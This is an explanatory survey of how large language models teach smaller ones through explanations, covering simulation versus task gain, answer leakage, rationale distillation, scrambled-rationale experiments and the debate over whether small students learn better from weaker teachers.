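# How large language models teach weaker models by explaining

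## Teachers, students and two ways to score an explanation

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. It can answer questions and explain its answers. Researchers have been giving these explanations to other language models, typically smaller and weaker ones, to test whether they help the weaker model do better. The model that produces the explanations, usually the stronger of the two, is called the *teacher*, and the model that receives them is called the *student*.

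*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) includes several exchanges between two of Meta's LLaMA models, a student with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and a teacher with 65 billion. One question asks whether the actress Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The student answered no when the teacher's explanation said only that Shields is an American actress and that the university is a private Ivy League institution in Philadelphia. It correctly answered yes when the teacher's whole explanation was "Brooke Shields attended Princeton University." That sentence does not state the answer, so the student still had to connect Princeton with the University of Pennsylvania and draw the conclusion.

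A *rationale* is a free-text explanation that gives the facts or reasoning behind an answer. A rationale that comes before the answer ("Y, so the answer is X") is a *chain of thought*, and one that comes after it ("the answer is X because Y") is a *post-hoc explanation*. The *gold label* is the answer that the dataset's makers treat as correct, which is "yes" for the Shields question. Teachers make mistakes, and when a teacher's answer differs from the gold label, its rationale will usually support a false answer.

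### In the prompt or in the weights

An explanation can reach a student in two ways. The teacher's text can go into the student's prompt, next to the question, which leaves the student's weights unchanged. Or developers can fine-tune the student on the text, which means training it further on new examples to change its weights.

Lu and Wang (2026), in *Universal Textual Teaching for LLMs*, write the two channels as a pair of optimisation problems. Let M(x; θ) be the output of a student with weights θ on a question x, let K(x) be whatever the teacher supplies for that question (answers, reasoning or an evaluation), and let F be a measure of how far the student falls short of it. Fine-tuning looks for better weights:

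choose θ to minimise the average of F(M(x; θ), K(x)).

Teaching through the prompt leaves θ alone and looks for a better piece of text P to put in front of the question:

choose P to minimise the average of F(M(P + x; θ), K(x)).

Fine-tuning requires access to the student's weights, which outsiders do not have for many commercial models, and it ties what the student learned to that one model. People can read and edit a piece of text and give it to another student, but the text takes up room in the prompt every time the student works.

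Whether the student can still see the explanation at test time matters more for judging a result. After fine-tuning, the student sees only the question, so anything it gained from the teacher has to be in its weights. Rationale distillation, which fine-tunes a student on a teacher's rationales along with the answers, works this way.

In the prompt channel, the student has an explanation at test time, but it may be about a different question. Saha and colleagues use both arrangements. In one, the teacher explains the question that the student is about to answer, as with Brooke Shields. In the other, the teacher explains a handful of questions, which go into the student's prompt as worked examples, and the student then answers new questions without the teacher's help. Lu and Wang go further by putting the teacher's lessons into a single general text, which they call a Primer, and the student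 reads it before every question. A student that improves only on explained questions may just be following hints, so testing it on unexplained ones shows whether it has picked up something it can reuse.

The teacher can also respond to a student's failed attempt. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such exchange about a puzzle from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The student, Google's Gemma-4-31B, saw that the output consisted of four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, but it treated two arms of the cross as mirror images when the rule called for rotations. The teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, named the mistake and listed the correct rotation for each arm. The student then redrew the 17-by-17 grid correctly. "Teacher" is only a role here, since Gemma-4-31B is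 better than gpt-oss-120B at solving these puzzles on a first attempt.

A student may learn different things from the same text depending on whether it is fine-tuned on the text or given it in a prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) took sets of invented facts and either fine-tuned a model on them or placed the whole set in its prompt, then asked questions that required reversing a fact or combining two of them. In most of their comparisons, models used the same information more flexibly when it was in the prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may be unable to say who A's son is, although it can easily do so when the statement is in its prompt. Fine-tuned models did somewhat better at reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and much better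 when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn beforehand with the facts in its prompt. These experiments tested facts more than rationales, but they make it unsafe to treat a gain from prompting as evidence about fine-tuning, or the reverse.

### Two purposes

The sentence about Princeton helped a weak model reach a correct answer. Someone could also use it to work out what LLaMA-65B itself would answer. In their review of earlier work, Saha and colleagues distinguish studies where the teacher explains so that the student can simulate the teacher better from studies where it explains so that the student can perform the task better. They place their own experiments in the second group. They note that researchers treat success at simulation as a sign of an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model really reached its answer), not as a direct measure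 of learning the task.

The two purposes have separate histories. The goal of helping the student perform the task comes from knowledge distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of large ones. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in the mid-2010s. The motive is largely economic. Lu and Wang write that a distilled student needs less computing and energy than its teacher, and more people can afford to run it. Researchers added rationales to the training data because they give the student more to learn from than answers alone.

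Simulation comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems intelligible to people. Its central term is *simulatability*. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with formalising the idea that a user should be able to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. In the early studies, people made the predictions. Much current work uses another model instead, and *simulator* covers either kind of predictor. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, one model answers a question and explains itself, and a separate model uses the explanation to predict the first model's answer to a related question.

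Correctness plays no part in this second purpose. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with graduate admissions. An applicant studies a committee's decisions on past applications to predict its decisions on new ones. If the committee also gives its reasons for each past decision, those reasons are useful to the extent that they improve the applicant's predictions, whether or not the committee chooses its students well. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes a related point about models. If the gold label is A and a model answers B, an explanation that gives good reasons for A will compare well with a human-written one, but it does not explain why the model chose B.

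### The scores in symbols

Write y for the gold label of a question x, and T(x) for the teacher's own answer to it. Let S(x) be the student's answer without explanations and S⁺(x) its answer with them, by whichever channel they came. P stands for the share of test questions on which the statement in brackets is true. The two scores are then

task gain = P[S⁺(x) = y] − P[S(x) = y]

simulation gain = P[S⁺(x) = T(x)] − P[S(x) = T(x)].

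*Task gain* is how much explanations raise the student's accuracy against gold labels. *Simulation gain* is calculated the same way but uses the teacher's outputs, right or wrong, as the answer key, so it measures how much better the student predicts the teacher.

When the teacher answers a question correctly, y and T(x) are the same, so the two scores can differ only on questions the teacher gets wrong. The size of the gap for real models has to be measured, but an invented example shows how it arises. A teacher answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. The student alone is right on 50 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20, so it gets 60 right. It also agrees with the teacher on 60 questions, because both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. If the explanations then persuade the student to adopt the teacher's answer every time, it gets 80 right and agrees with the teacher on all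 100. The task gain is 20 points and the simulation gain is 40. They differ because the student now gets 10 questions wrong that it used to get right, and each of these lowers the task gain and raises the simulation gain.

Published versions of task gain follow the formula closely. In *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a student model with frozen weights converses with a teacher about a mathematics problem and then takes a test on that problem. The score is the student's probability of answering correctly with the conversation in its prompt minus the probability without the conversation. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, *Sherpa* estimates each probability by testing the student repeatedly.

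Simulation gain comes in more varieties, because the simulator can be given explanations either during training or when it makes its predictions. Pruthi and colleagues train one student on the teacher's answers alone and another on the answers with explanations, then test both on new inputs without explanations. The procedure uses no gold labels. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, do no training in their main experiment. They give a reader model a passage, a question about it and the target model's answer, and ask it to predict the target model's answer to a different question about the same passage, called a *counterfactual*. The reader predicts once without the target model's explanation of its original answer and once with it, and the score is the difference.

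Both formulas subtract a baseline, but studies choose different ones. In the study by Saha and colleagues, the student writes its own rationale when the teacher gives no explanation, so the comparison is between the teacher's reasoning and the student's. Cupiał and colleagues need a stricter control because their student makes several attempts at each problem, and a second attempt may succeed through luck or extra computation. They therefore also run the student with only an instruction to revise its solution, and accuracy can rise under that instruction too. Without this control, a before-and-after difference would overstate the teacher's effect by including improvements that the student made alone.

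### Answer leakage

Either score can rise simply because the explanation gives away the answer, a problem known as *answer leakage*. In one problem from GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the student must find the total. The full rationale shows that she sold 24 in May, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72. A student that receives this text can copy the last number. This raises its accuracy and its agreement with a teacher that answered 72, even though the student hasn't learned any arithmetic or understood the teacher.

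Saha and colleagues deal with this by passing on only the first step of a GSM8k rationale. The student would learn that Natalia sold 24 clips in May but would have to do the addition itself. Xu and colleagues don't limit how much working the teacher shows, but a separate model checks each message and blocks any that reveals the final answer. Cupiał and colleagues instruct their teachers not to state the answer and have another model check a sample of the exchanges for violations. For simulation, Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at test time, since an explanation of the test input can indirectly encode the teacher's output even if it never states it.

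Hase and colleagues measure leakage instead of forbidding it. They show the simulator the explanation without the question. If the simulator still predicts the model's answer, they class the explanation as leaking and score it separately from the rest. They do not consider leakage a fault in itself, because people's explanations often leak too.

The boundary between a strong hint and a leak is therefore partly a convention. In the ARC-AGI exchange, the teacher told the student exactly how to rotate each arm of the cross, which left the student little to do except draw carefully. A check for the final answer would presumably let the message through, because the teacher never printed the finished grid. A rule like the one for GSM8k, which gives the student only one step, would have blocked most of it. Published gains on two tasks may differ partly because the studies drew this line in different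 places.

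## Training a student on the teacher's written reasoning

By 2022 researchers knew that large models answered multi-step questions more accurately when prompted to write a chain of thought first. The technique failed on small models. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues noted in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) that it even lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which mostly wrote illogical chains. Large models, however, were expensive to run. Hsieh, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) that a model with 175 billion parameters needed at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. Within months of each other, several groups responded to these problems with rationale distillation, which fine-tunes a small model on rationales written by a large one.

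### Building the training set

To prompt the teacher, Hsieh and colleagues placed about ten worked examples per task before each new question. Each example contained a question, a rationale and an answer. The teacher, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, continued the pattern by writing a rationale and an answer for the new question. Repeating this for every question produces a training set without anyone having to answer the questions beforehand. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used no worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question and had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write the reasoning and answer.

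When gold labels exist, developers can discard rationales that led the teacher to a wrong answer, as Magister and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both did. But PaLM solved only 60% of the GSM8K training problems, so this filter alone would have discarded 40% of its rationales. Magister and colleagues therefore put the gold label in the prompt, between the question and the rationale, and the share of usable rationales rose to 79%. In a sample they examined, most of the benefit came from rationales in which PaLM had repaired a wrong or missing step, rather than from faulty reasoning with the correct answer copied onto the end.

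Hsieh and colleagues did not filter PaLM's output. If a dataset had human labels, they trained the student on those labels and PaLM's rationales. If it did not, they used PaLM's answers as labels, including the wrong ones.

This kind of filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. Ho and colleagues read the rationales that had passed it on Date Understanding, a multiple-choice test about calendar dates, and found errors or misleading steps in 28%. Removing these by hand left 123 of the 170 examples. A student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 55% when trained on those 123, compared with 60% on all 170 and 50% on a random 123. Sound rationales apparently helped more per example, but not enough to make up for the smaller training set. The test had only 111 questions, so each five-point gap amounts to five or six answers. The experiments with shuffled rationales in the next section give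 a better idea of how much the logic matters.

### Two layouts for one example

Hsieh and colleagues trained the student on two tasks at once: producing the answer to a question, and producing the rationale for it. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale.

L_label is the cross-entropy between the student's output and the answer, averaged over all training questions. Cross-entropy is low when the student gives a high probability to the target text. L_rationale is the same average with the rationale as the target, and λ sets how heavily the rationales count. A tag in front of the question, either "label" or "rationale", indicates which output the student should produce.

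Magister et al. and Ho et al. used a simpler layout, in which the student writes the rationale and then the answer as one continuous text. In an example problem from Hsieh et al., Jesse's room is 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, she already has 16 square feet of carpet, and the student must say how much more she needs. The training data for this problem in each of the two layouts is shown below.

| Layout | Input | Target |
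|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, first copy | "label" + question | (11 × 15) − 16 |
| Two tasks, second copy | "rationale" + question | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. |
| Rationale first | question | Area = length × width. Jesse's room has 11 × 15 square feet. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. |

The difference shows up most clearly in the probabilities. Write x for the question, r for the rationale and a for the answer. For a single example, the two-task layout minimises

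−log P(a | x) − λ log P(r | x),

while the rationale-first layout minimises

−log P(r | x) − log P(a | x, r).

Apart from the weight λ, the two layouts differ only in the answer term. In the two-task layout, the student learns to go straight from the question to the answer, so at test time its developers can use the "label" tag alone, without having the student generate a rationale. Running it therefore takes no more compute than running a student trained without rationales, even though learning to write them has changed the weights it uses for answering. In the rationale-first layout, the answer depends on r, so the student must write out its reasoning for every new question, and a mistake in that reasoning can carry over into the answer.

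Hsieh and colleagues also considered giving the student the teacher's rationale as part of its input. They decided against it because the teacher would then have to write a rationale for every question the student ever received.

### What the rationales added

Their students were versions of T5, an open Google model, with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. They tested these students on four datasets. In e-SNLI and ANLI, the student judges whether one statement follows from another. CQA consists of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 220-million-parameter student when trained on all the training data with human labels.

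| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale first, then label | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks, rationales from GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks, rationales from PaLM (540 billion) | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Training with PaLM's rationales raised the student's scores over training on labels alone by 6 points on ANLI, about 3 on SVAMP and about 1 on each of the other two datasets.

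The savings in data were larger. On e-SNLI, the student needed only 12.5% of the training examples to beat a student trained on all of them with labels alone. It needed 25% on ANLI, 75% on CQA and 80% on SVAMP. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a rationale can directly supply knowledge, such as the formula for an area, that a small model would otherwise need many examples to learn.

The most noted result was that students outperformed their teacher. The 220-million-parameter T5 beat PaLM on e-SNLI, the 770-million one did so on ANLI and SVAMP, and the 11-billion one on CQA. On ANLI, the student needed only 80% of the training data to beat PaLM. These comparisons somewhat favour the students, which had trained on thousands of examples of one task, while PaLM, a general model, had seen about ten in its prompt. More surprisingly, the 11-billion-parameter student also beat PaLM on three of the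 four datasets when its only labels were PaLM's own answers. One likely reason is that many of PaLM's errors followed no pattern, so a student could learn the regularities in its answers without reproducing every mistake. The student fell short on SVAMP, which had just 800 examples, but caught up once Hsieh and colleagues added unlabelled problems from another dataset.

The rationale-first layout did worse than the two-task one on all four tasks, and slightly worse than training on labels alone on ANLI and CQA. But Magister and colleagues had earlier found that it helped a lot. Their 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 8.1% on GSM8K after training on answers alone and 22.0% after training on PaLM's rationales. The second score rose to 38.2% when a calculator corrected the model's arithmetic, compared with 56.9% for PaLM without a calculator. A GSM8K problem takes several steps of calculation,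 and a small model can hardly do them all while producing a single number. Writing the steps down lets it do them one at a time. Jesse's problem doesn't require this, because the target is an expression that doesn't have to be evaluated.

Results on questions that depend on facts fit this reading. In Magister and colleagues' results table, the student trained on PaLM's rationales scored 67.2% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions like the one about Brooke Shields. This is slightly below the 68.1% reported without rationales. Their text reports a rise to 72.0%, but the table gives that figure for training on the reasoning that came with the dataset. Ho and colleagues saw the same split in their largest student. Rationales raised its accuracy on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, from 15% to 33%, but lowered it on commonsense questions from 76% to 57%. A rationale can show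 a student how to proceed, but a small model that lacks the relevant facts will have to invent them when it writes its own rationale.

Ho and colleagues also got better results from the same questions by sampling up to 64 different rationales for each one. This raised the student's score from 33% to 53% on MultiArith and from 13% to 30% on SVAMP. Part of what the student learned was specific to the datasets, since many of their problems come from a small number of templates. When Ho and colleagues used different templates for training and testing, the MultiArith score without the extra rationales fell from 34% to 21%.

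### Making the answer follow from the rationale

A student that writes a rationale and then an answer may still not base the answer on the rationale. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traced this to two causes. First, teachers often write uninformative rationales. Of 100 that GPT-3 produced for StrategyQA, 42 added nothing to the question and 37 did not support the answer. Second, students learn shortcuts from the wording of a question directly to its answer.

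To deal with the empty rationales they changed the teacher's decoding, the procedure that picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). The teacher sees the question and the gold label a*, and would ordinarily pick the most probable token. Wang and colleagues ran it a second time with a different answer a′ in the prompt, either a blank or a wrong answer, and picked the token t with the highest value of

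log P(t | a*) + [log P(t | a*) − log P(t | a′)],

where both probabilities also depend on the question and on the text so far. The term in square brackets is large for words that become more likely because of the correct answer, and close to zero for words that would fit any answer. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Ordinary decoding gave the remark that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. With "yes" as the contrasting answer, the teacher wrote that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain could not pick strawberries.

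Against the shortcuts, they added a term to the student's loss. The teacher also wrote a rationale r′ for a wrong answer a′, as though it were correct. The student then received the question together with r′ and had to produce a′:

L = −log P(r, a* | x) − log P(a′ | x, r′).

The second term covers only the answer, so the student does not learn to write bad rationales. A tag marks which kind each example is. Since the same question now leads to different answers depending on the rationale, the student can't determine the answer from the question's wording alone.

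Wang and colleagues used the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX as teacher and a 3-billion-parameter T5 as student. Human judges found that 63% of the teacher's rationales supported the answer when it decoded against a wrong answer, up from 48% with ordinary decoding, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other. For the students, the main measure was simulation gain, meaning how much a student's rationale helps predict that student's answer. Both changes raised this score, while accuracy on the tasks stayed about the same.

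Answer leakage can distort this measure, because many of the rationales end by restating the answer. Wang and colleagues took the measure from Hase and colleagues, but their own formula does not score leaking rationales separately. Another of their tests partly avoids this problem. They replaced half the words in each student's rationale at random and had the student answer from the damaged text. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points on CQA, which suggests that it had hardly been using its rationales. Students trained with the new decoding and the extra loss term lost considerably more. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their rationales.

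### Long traces from reasoning models

The rationales of 2022 and 2023 were a few sentences long. Developers have since built reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought, or *trace*, before they answer, trying different approaches and checking their work. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* that fine-tuning small models on these traces has become the main form of chain-of-thought distillation. The general method, described in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026), is to sample several solutions to each problem from the teacher, select or edit them, and fine-tune the student on the results. The student learns to write the trace and then the answer, as in the layout of Magister and colleagues. Developers have largely given up the advantage of the two-task layout, which let the student skip the reasoning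 at test time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular in early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned open models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. For small models, this worked better than reinforcement learning alone, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral combined the two methods, first training a 24-billion-parameter student on correct traces from its larger model and then continuing with reinforcement learning.

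In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest account of how to build such a dataset, based on more than 1,000 controlled experiments. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science, with traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and up to 16 solutions per question. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and beat DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size by 15 points. They tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, but none beat keeping every answer, so they did no filtering. This agrees with what Ho and colleagues had found on a far smaller scale.

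Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, measured how much traces add to the answers, whereas Guha and colleagues had compared datasets of traces only with one another. They collected about 283,000 correct solutions from Qwen3.5-397B and trained students on either the full solutions or the answers alone. For GSM8K problems like the one about Natalia's clips, the teacher's reasoning averaged about 4,700 characters. The best student, with 9 billion parameters, scored 86.2% across a broad set of tests after training on full traces and 78.1% after training on answers alone. It scored 83.0% after training on traces that another model had shortened to about a seventh of their length, which preserved more than half of the gain.

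The 8-point difference comes from runs with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Griot and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the answer-only student dropped to 55.0%, but in nearly every case it had kept writing until it hit the length limit. The whole 31-point gap should therefore not be credited to the reasoning in the traces.

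*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored below 1% on GSM8K before any training, 3% after training on questions and answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from commercial models. These are the paper's most dramatic figures, and they also call for caution, because before training the model was probably not yet giving answers in the expected form. On the harder MATH dataset, traces raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

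### The same text for every student

In all of these studies, the teacher finishes writing before the student starts to learn. Hsieh and colleagues used PaLM's rationales to train students that differed fiftyfold in size, and Griot and colleagues gave the same traces to models with 0.8 billion and 20 billion parameters. A student therefore gets full explanations of questions it could already answer and no extra help with those it keeps getting wrong. Guha and colleagues selected programming questions for difficulty, but they used GPT-4o-mini to judge it rather than the student's own results. The explanations also aren't adjusted to what a student can absorb, although very small students can do worse with long traces than with short ones.

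Some recent methods start with the student's own reasoning instead of the teacher's. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes one for questions that come with supporting documents. The student first attempts each question. The method then uses the documents to correct the attempts and selects which corrected versions to train the student on. Two students that make different mistakes would therefore learn from different texts.

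## What a student takes from a rationale, and which teachers suit it

A student that improves after training on a teacher's rationales may have learned to follow the reasoning. Researchers have tested this by training students on rationales damaged in controlled ways. If the improvement depends on the reasoning, it should disappear when the reasoning no longer makes sense.

### Scrambled rationales

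Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, ran several tests of this kind. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B, each question with its gold label, and it wrote a rationale for that label. They then trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA (the CQA of the previous section) has five options per question. OpenBookQA covers elementary science and has four, and QuaRel covers simple comparisons and has two. One QuaRel question asks who could probably pitch a baseball faster, a nerd or a bodybuilder, and the rationale cites the bodybuilder's greater strength.

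The students learned to write the rationale either before the label or after it. For each position, Wadhwa and colleagues also trained students on rationales with shuffled words. In another test, they kept only 15 tokens of each rationale, out of an average of 36. They chose the tokens using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the three students.

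| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale before label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Rationale after label | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale before label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Shuffled rationale after label | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| 15 key tokens after label | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| 15 key tokens, shuffled, after label | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
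| 15 words similar to the label, after it | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Rationales helped in both positions, but they helped more after the label. A student trained that way gives its answer first, so the whole benefit must come from what training did to its weights. In the notation of the previous section, this layout minimises

−log P(a | x) − log P(r | x, a).

Its answer term is the same as in Hsieh and colleagues' two-task layout, which also did better than writing the rationale first.

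Shuffling the words of a rationale that followed the label lowered the students' accuracy by only about one point on average. When the rationale came before the label, shuffling cut their average accuracy from about 70% to 33%. Masking, which replaces random tokens with a blank symbol, had a similar effect. With 60% of the tokens masked, students that wrote the rationale first did worse than students trained on labels alone. Students that wrote it after the label kept some of their gain over label-only training, and heavier masking reduced their accuracy to the label-only score but no lower.

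The collapse in the rationale-first layout was too large to be explained by the loss of a good argument alone, so it does not prove that these students had been relying on the logic. A student that lost only that help should fall back to roughly the label-only score. These students fell much further, and on QuaRel they scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably often failed to give a valid answer at all. A student that has learned to write gibberish before answering has to answer with that gibberish in front of it. Wadhwa and colleagues saw such failures with masking, where students wrote one blank symbol after another, often until they reached the length limit.

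Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether any extra text would produce the same gains by putting meaningless placeholder tokens before the label. A few tokens improved GPT-2, but the benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens, later declined, and never matched that of real rationales. Adding fifteen words close in meaning to the label had no effect. The useful words were specific to the question. For the baseball question, they included "strength", "throw" and "faster", which link the bodybuilder to the answer. On QuaRel, students trained on important words chosen by hired people averaged 73.4%, lower than those trained on words chosen by the automatic method.

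These results make "understanding" a poor name for the benefit, because a student can get nearly all of it from a list of words in random order, which contains no argument. The student seems to learn which ideas connect a question of this kind to its answer. This is still real information, and a person could often reconstruct the point from the same shuffled words. But a rise in accuracy cannot show that the student followed the teacher's reasoning.

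The finding may not extend far beyond commonsense questions, which a model can often answer in one step. On GSM8K's multi-step problems, Magister and colleagues got their large gains by having the student write the steps before the answer.

### Structure and correctness in long traces

Long traces from reasoning models always come before the answer, so the order of their contents should matter. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of disrupting this order with those of corrupting the content of individual steps. They took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in different ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version. To alter the structure, they had another model divide each trace into steps wherever the teacher backtracked, checked itself or changed direction.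 They then shuffled, deleted or inserted steps, leaving the written-out solution at the end intact. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Only traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
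| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the solution | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted at the highest rate | 44.5 |

Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer gave the student about two thirds of the usual gain. Shuffling the steps of correct traces removed the gain, and deleting steps or inserting extra ones left the student worse than before training. With two thirds of the steps deleted, the student still picked up the look of careful reasoning, producing nine times as many tokens as the untrained model and 45 times as many words like "wait", but its accuracy did not improve.

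The small differences in the table mean little. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and three of them account for most of the 3.2-point drop from training on wrong answers. Removing 20% of the "wait" sentences also did more harm than removing 50%, which suggests that chance alone can move a score by a few points. The losses from broken structure are too large for chance to explain.

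A trace with a wrong final answer may still contain many sound steps. Content does matter at some point, since the student's performance collapsed when every digit was random. But a coherent attempt at a hard problem can be useful training material even if it fails, which helps explain why Guha and colleagues gained nothing by filtering out traces with wrong answers.

Li, Cao and colleagues also found that LoRA worked about as well as updating the whole model. They take this as a sign that the student was learning how to organise its reasoning more than it was learning new facts. But their student had 32 billion parameters and probably already knew most of the necessary mathematics.

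### Whether small students need weaker teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the Qwen students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

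| Student parameters | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. The two small Llama students fit this pattern, which Li, Yue and colleagues call the small model learnability gap. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. The 3-billion-parameter students of both families did slightly better with the larger teacher, and results for the smaller students varied when the teachers came from the Gemma or Llama families.

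Small students trained on long traces sometimes repeated the same thoughts and never stopped. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size, so a lack of background knowledge may partly explain the problem. The words whose probabilities changed most in training were markers of style, such as "wait" and "but".

As a remedy, Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9% after training on this mix, better than with either kind alone, and its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long traces only. The student scored 45.8% when trained on solutions from the large and small teachers mixed in the same proportion.

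### The missing baseline

All of these comparisons are between trained students. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeats the experiments on the Qwen students with the published data and code, and adds the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases training had lowered the scores, so the original comparison had largely measured which teacher lowered them less. The students were recent models that could already solve such problems.

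The test of the mixing remedy had a separate flaw. The mixture runs used larger batches than the runs they were compared with, so they updated the student's weights only a tenth as often. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same batch size in every run with a 7-billion-parameter student, plain training on the large teacher's solutions did as well as the mixture or better. Fewer updates may have left more of the student's original ability intact. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not repeat this check on the 3-billion-parameter student for which Li, Yue and colleagues reported their main gains.

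They also objected that the original study trained only on problems both teachers had solved, so that the two sets of solutions would differ in style but not in coverage. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the explanations, but someone choosing a teacher would use all of its correct solutions, and a stronger teacher produces more of them, especially on hard problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore designed a new comparison around that practical choice. They used 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, choosing those on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and learned from every example their teacher solved. This time distillation usually helped. They counted a task as showing a gap if the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher and this advantage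 shrank or reversed as students grew. Among the tasks where distillation worked, 8 of 11 showed a gap when the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, but only 2 of 10 did when one teacher wrote short traces and the other long ones.

A very small student may still be better off with a weaker teacher, despite the 8-in-11 result. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the published scores for the 0.5-billion-parameter student were 49.7% with the 14-billion teacher and 45.2% with the 72-billion one. The three larger students scored about two points higher with the larger teacher. Most of these results, however, come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task.

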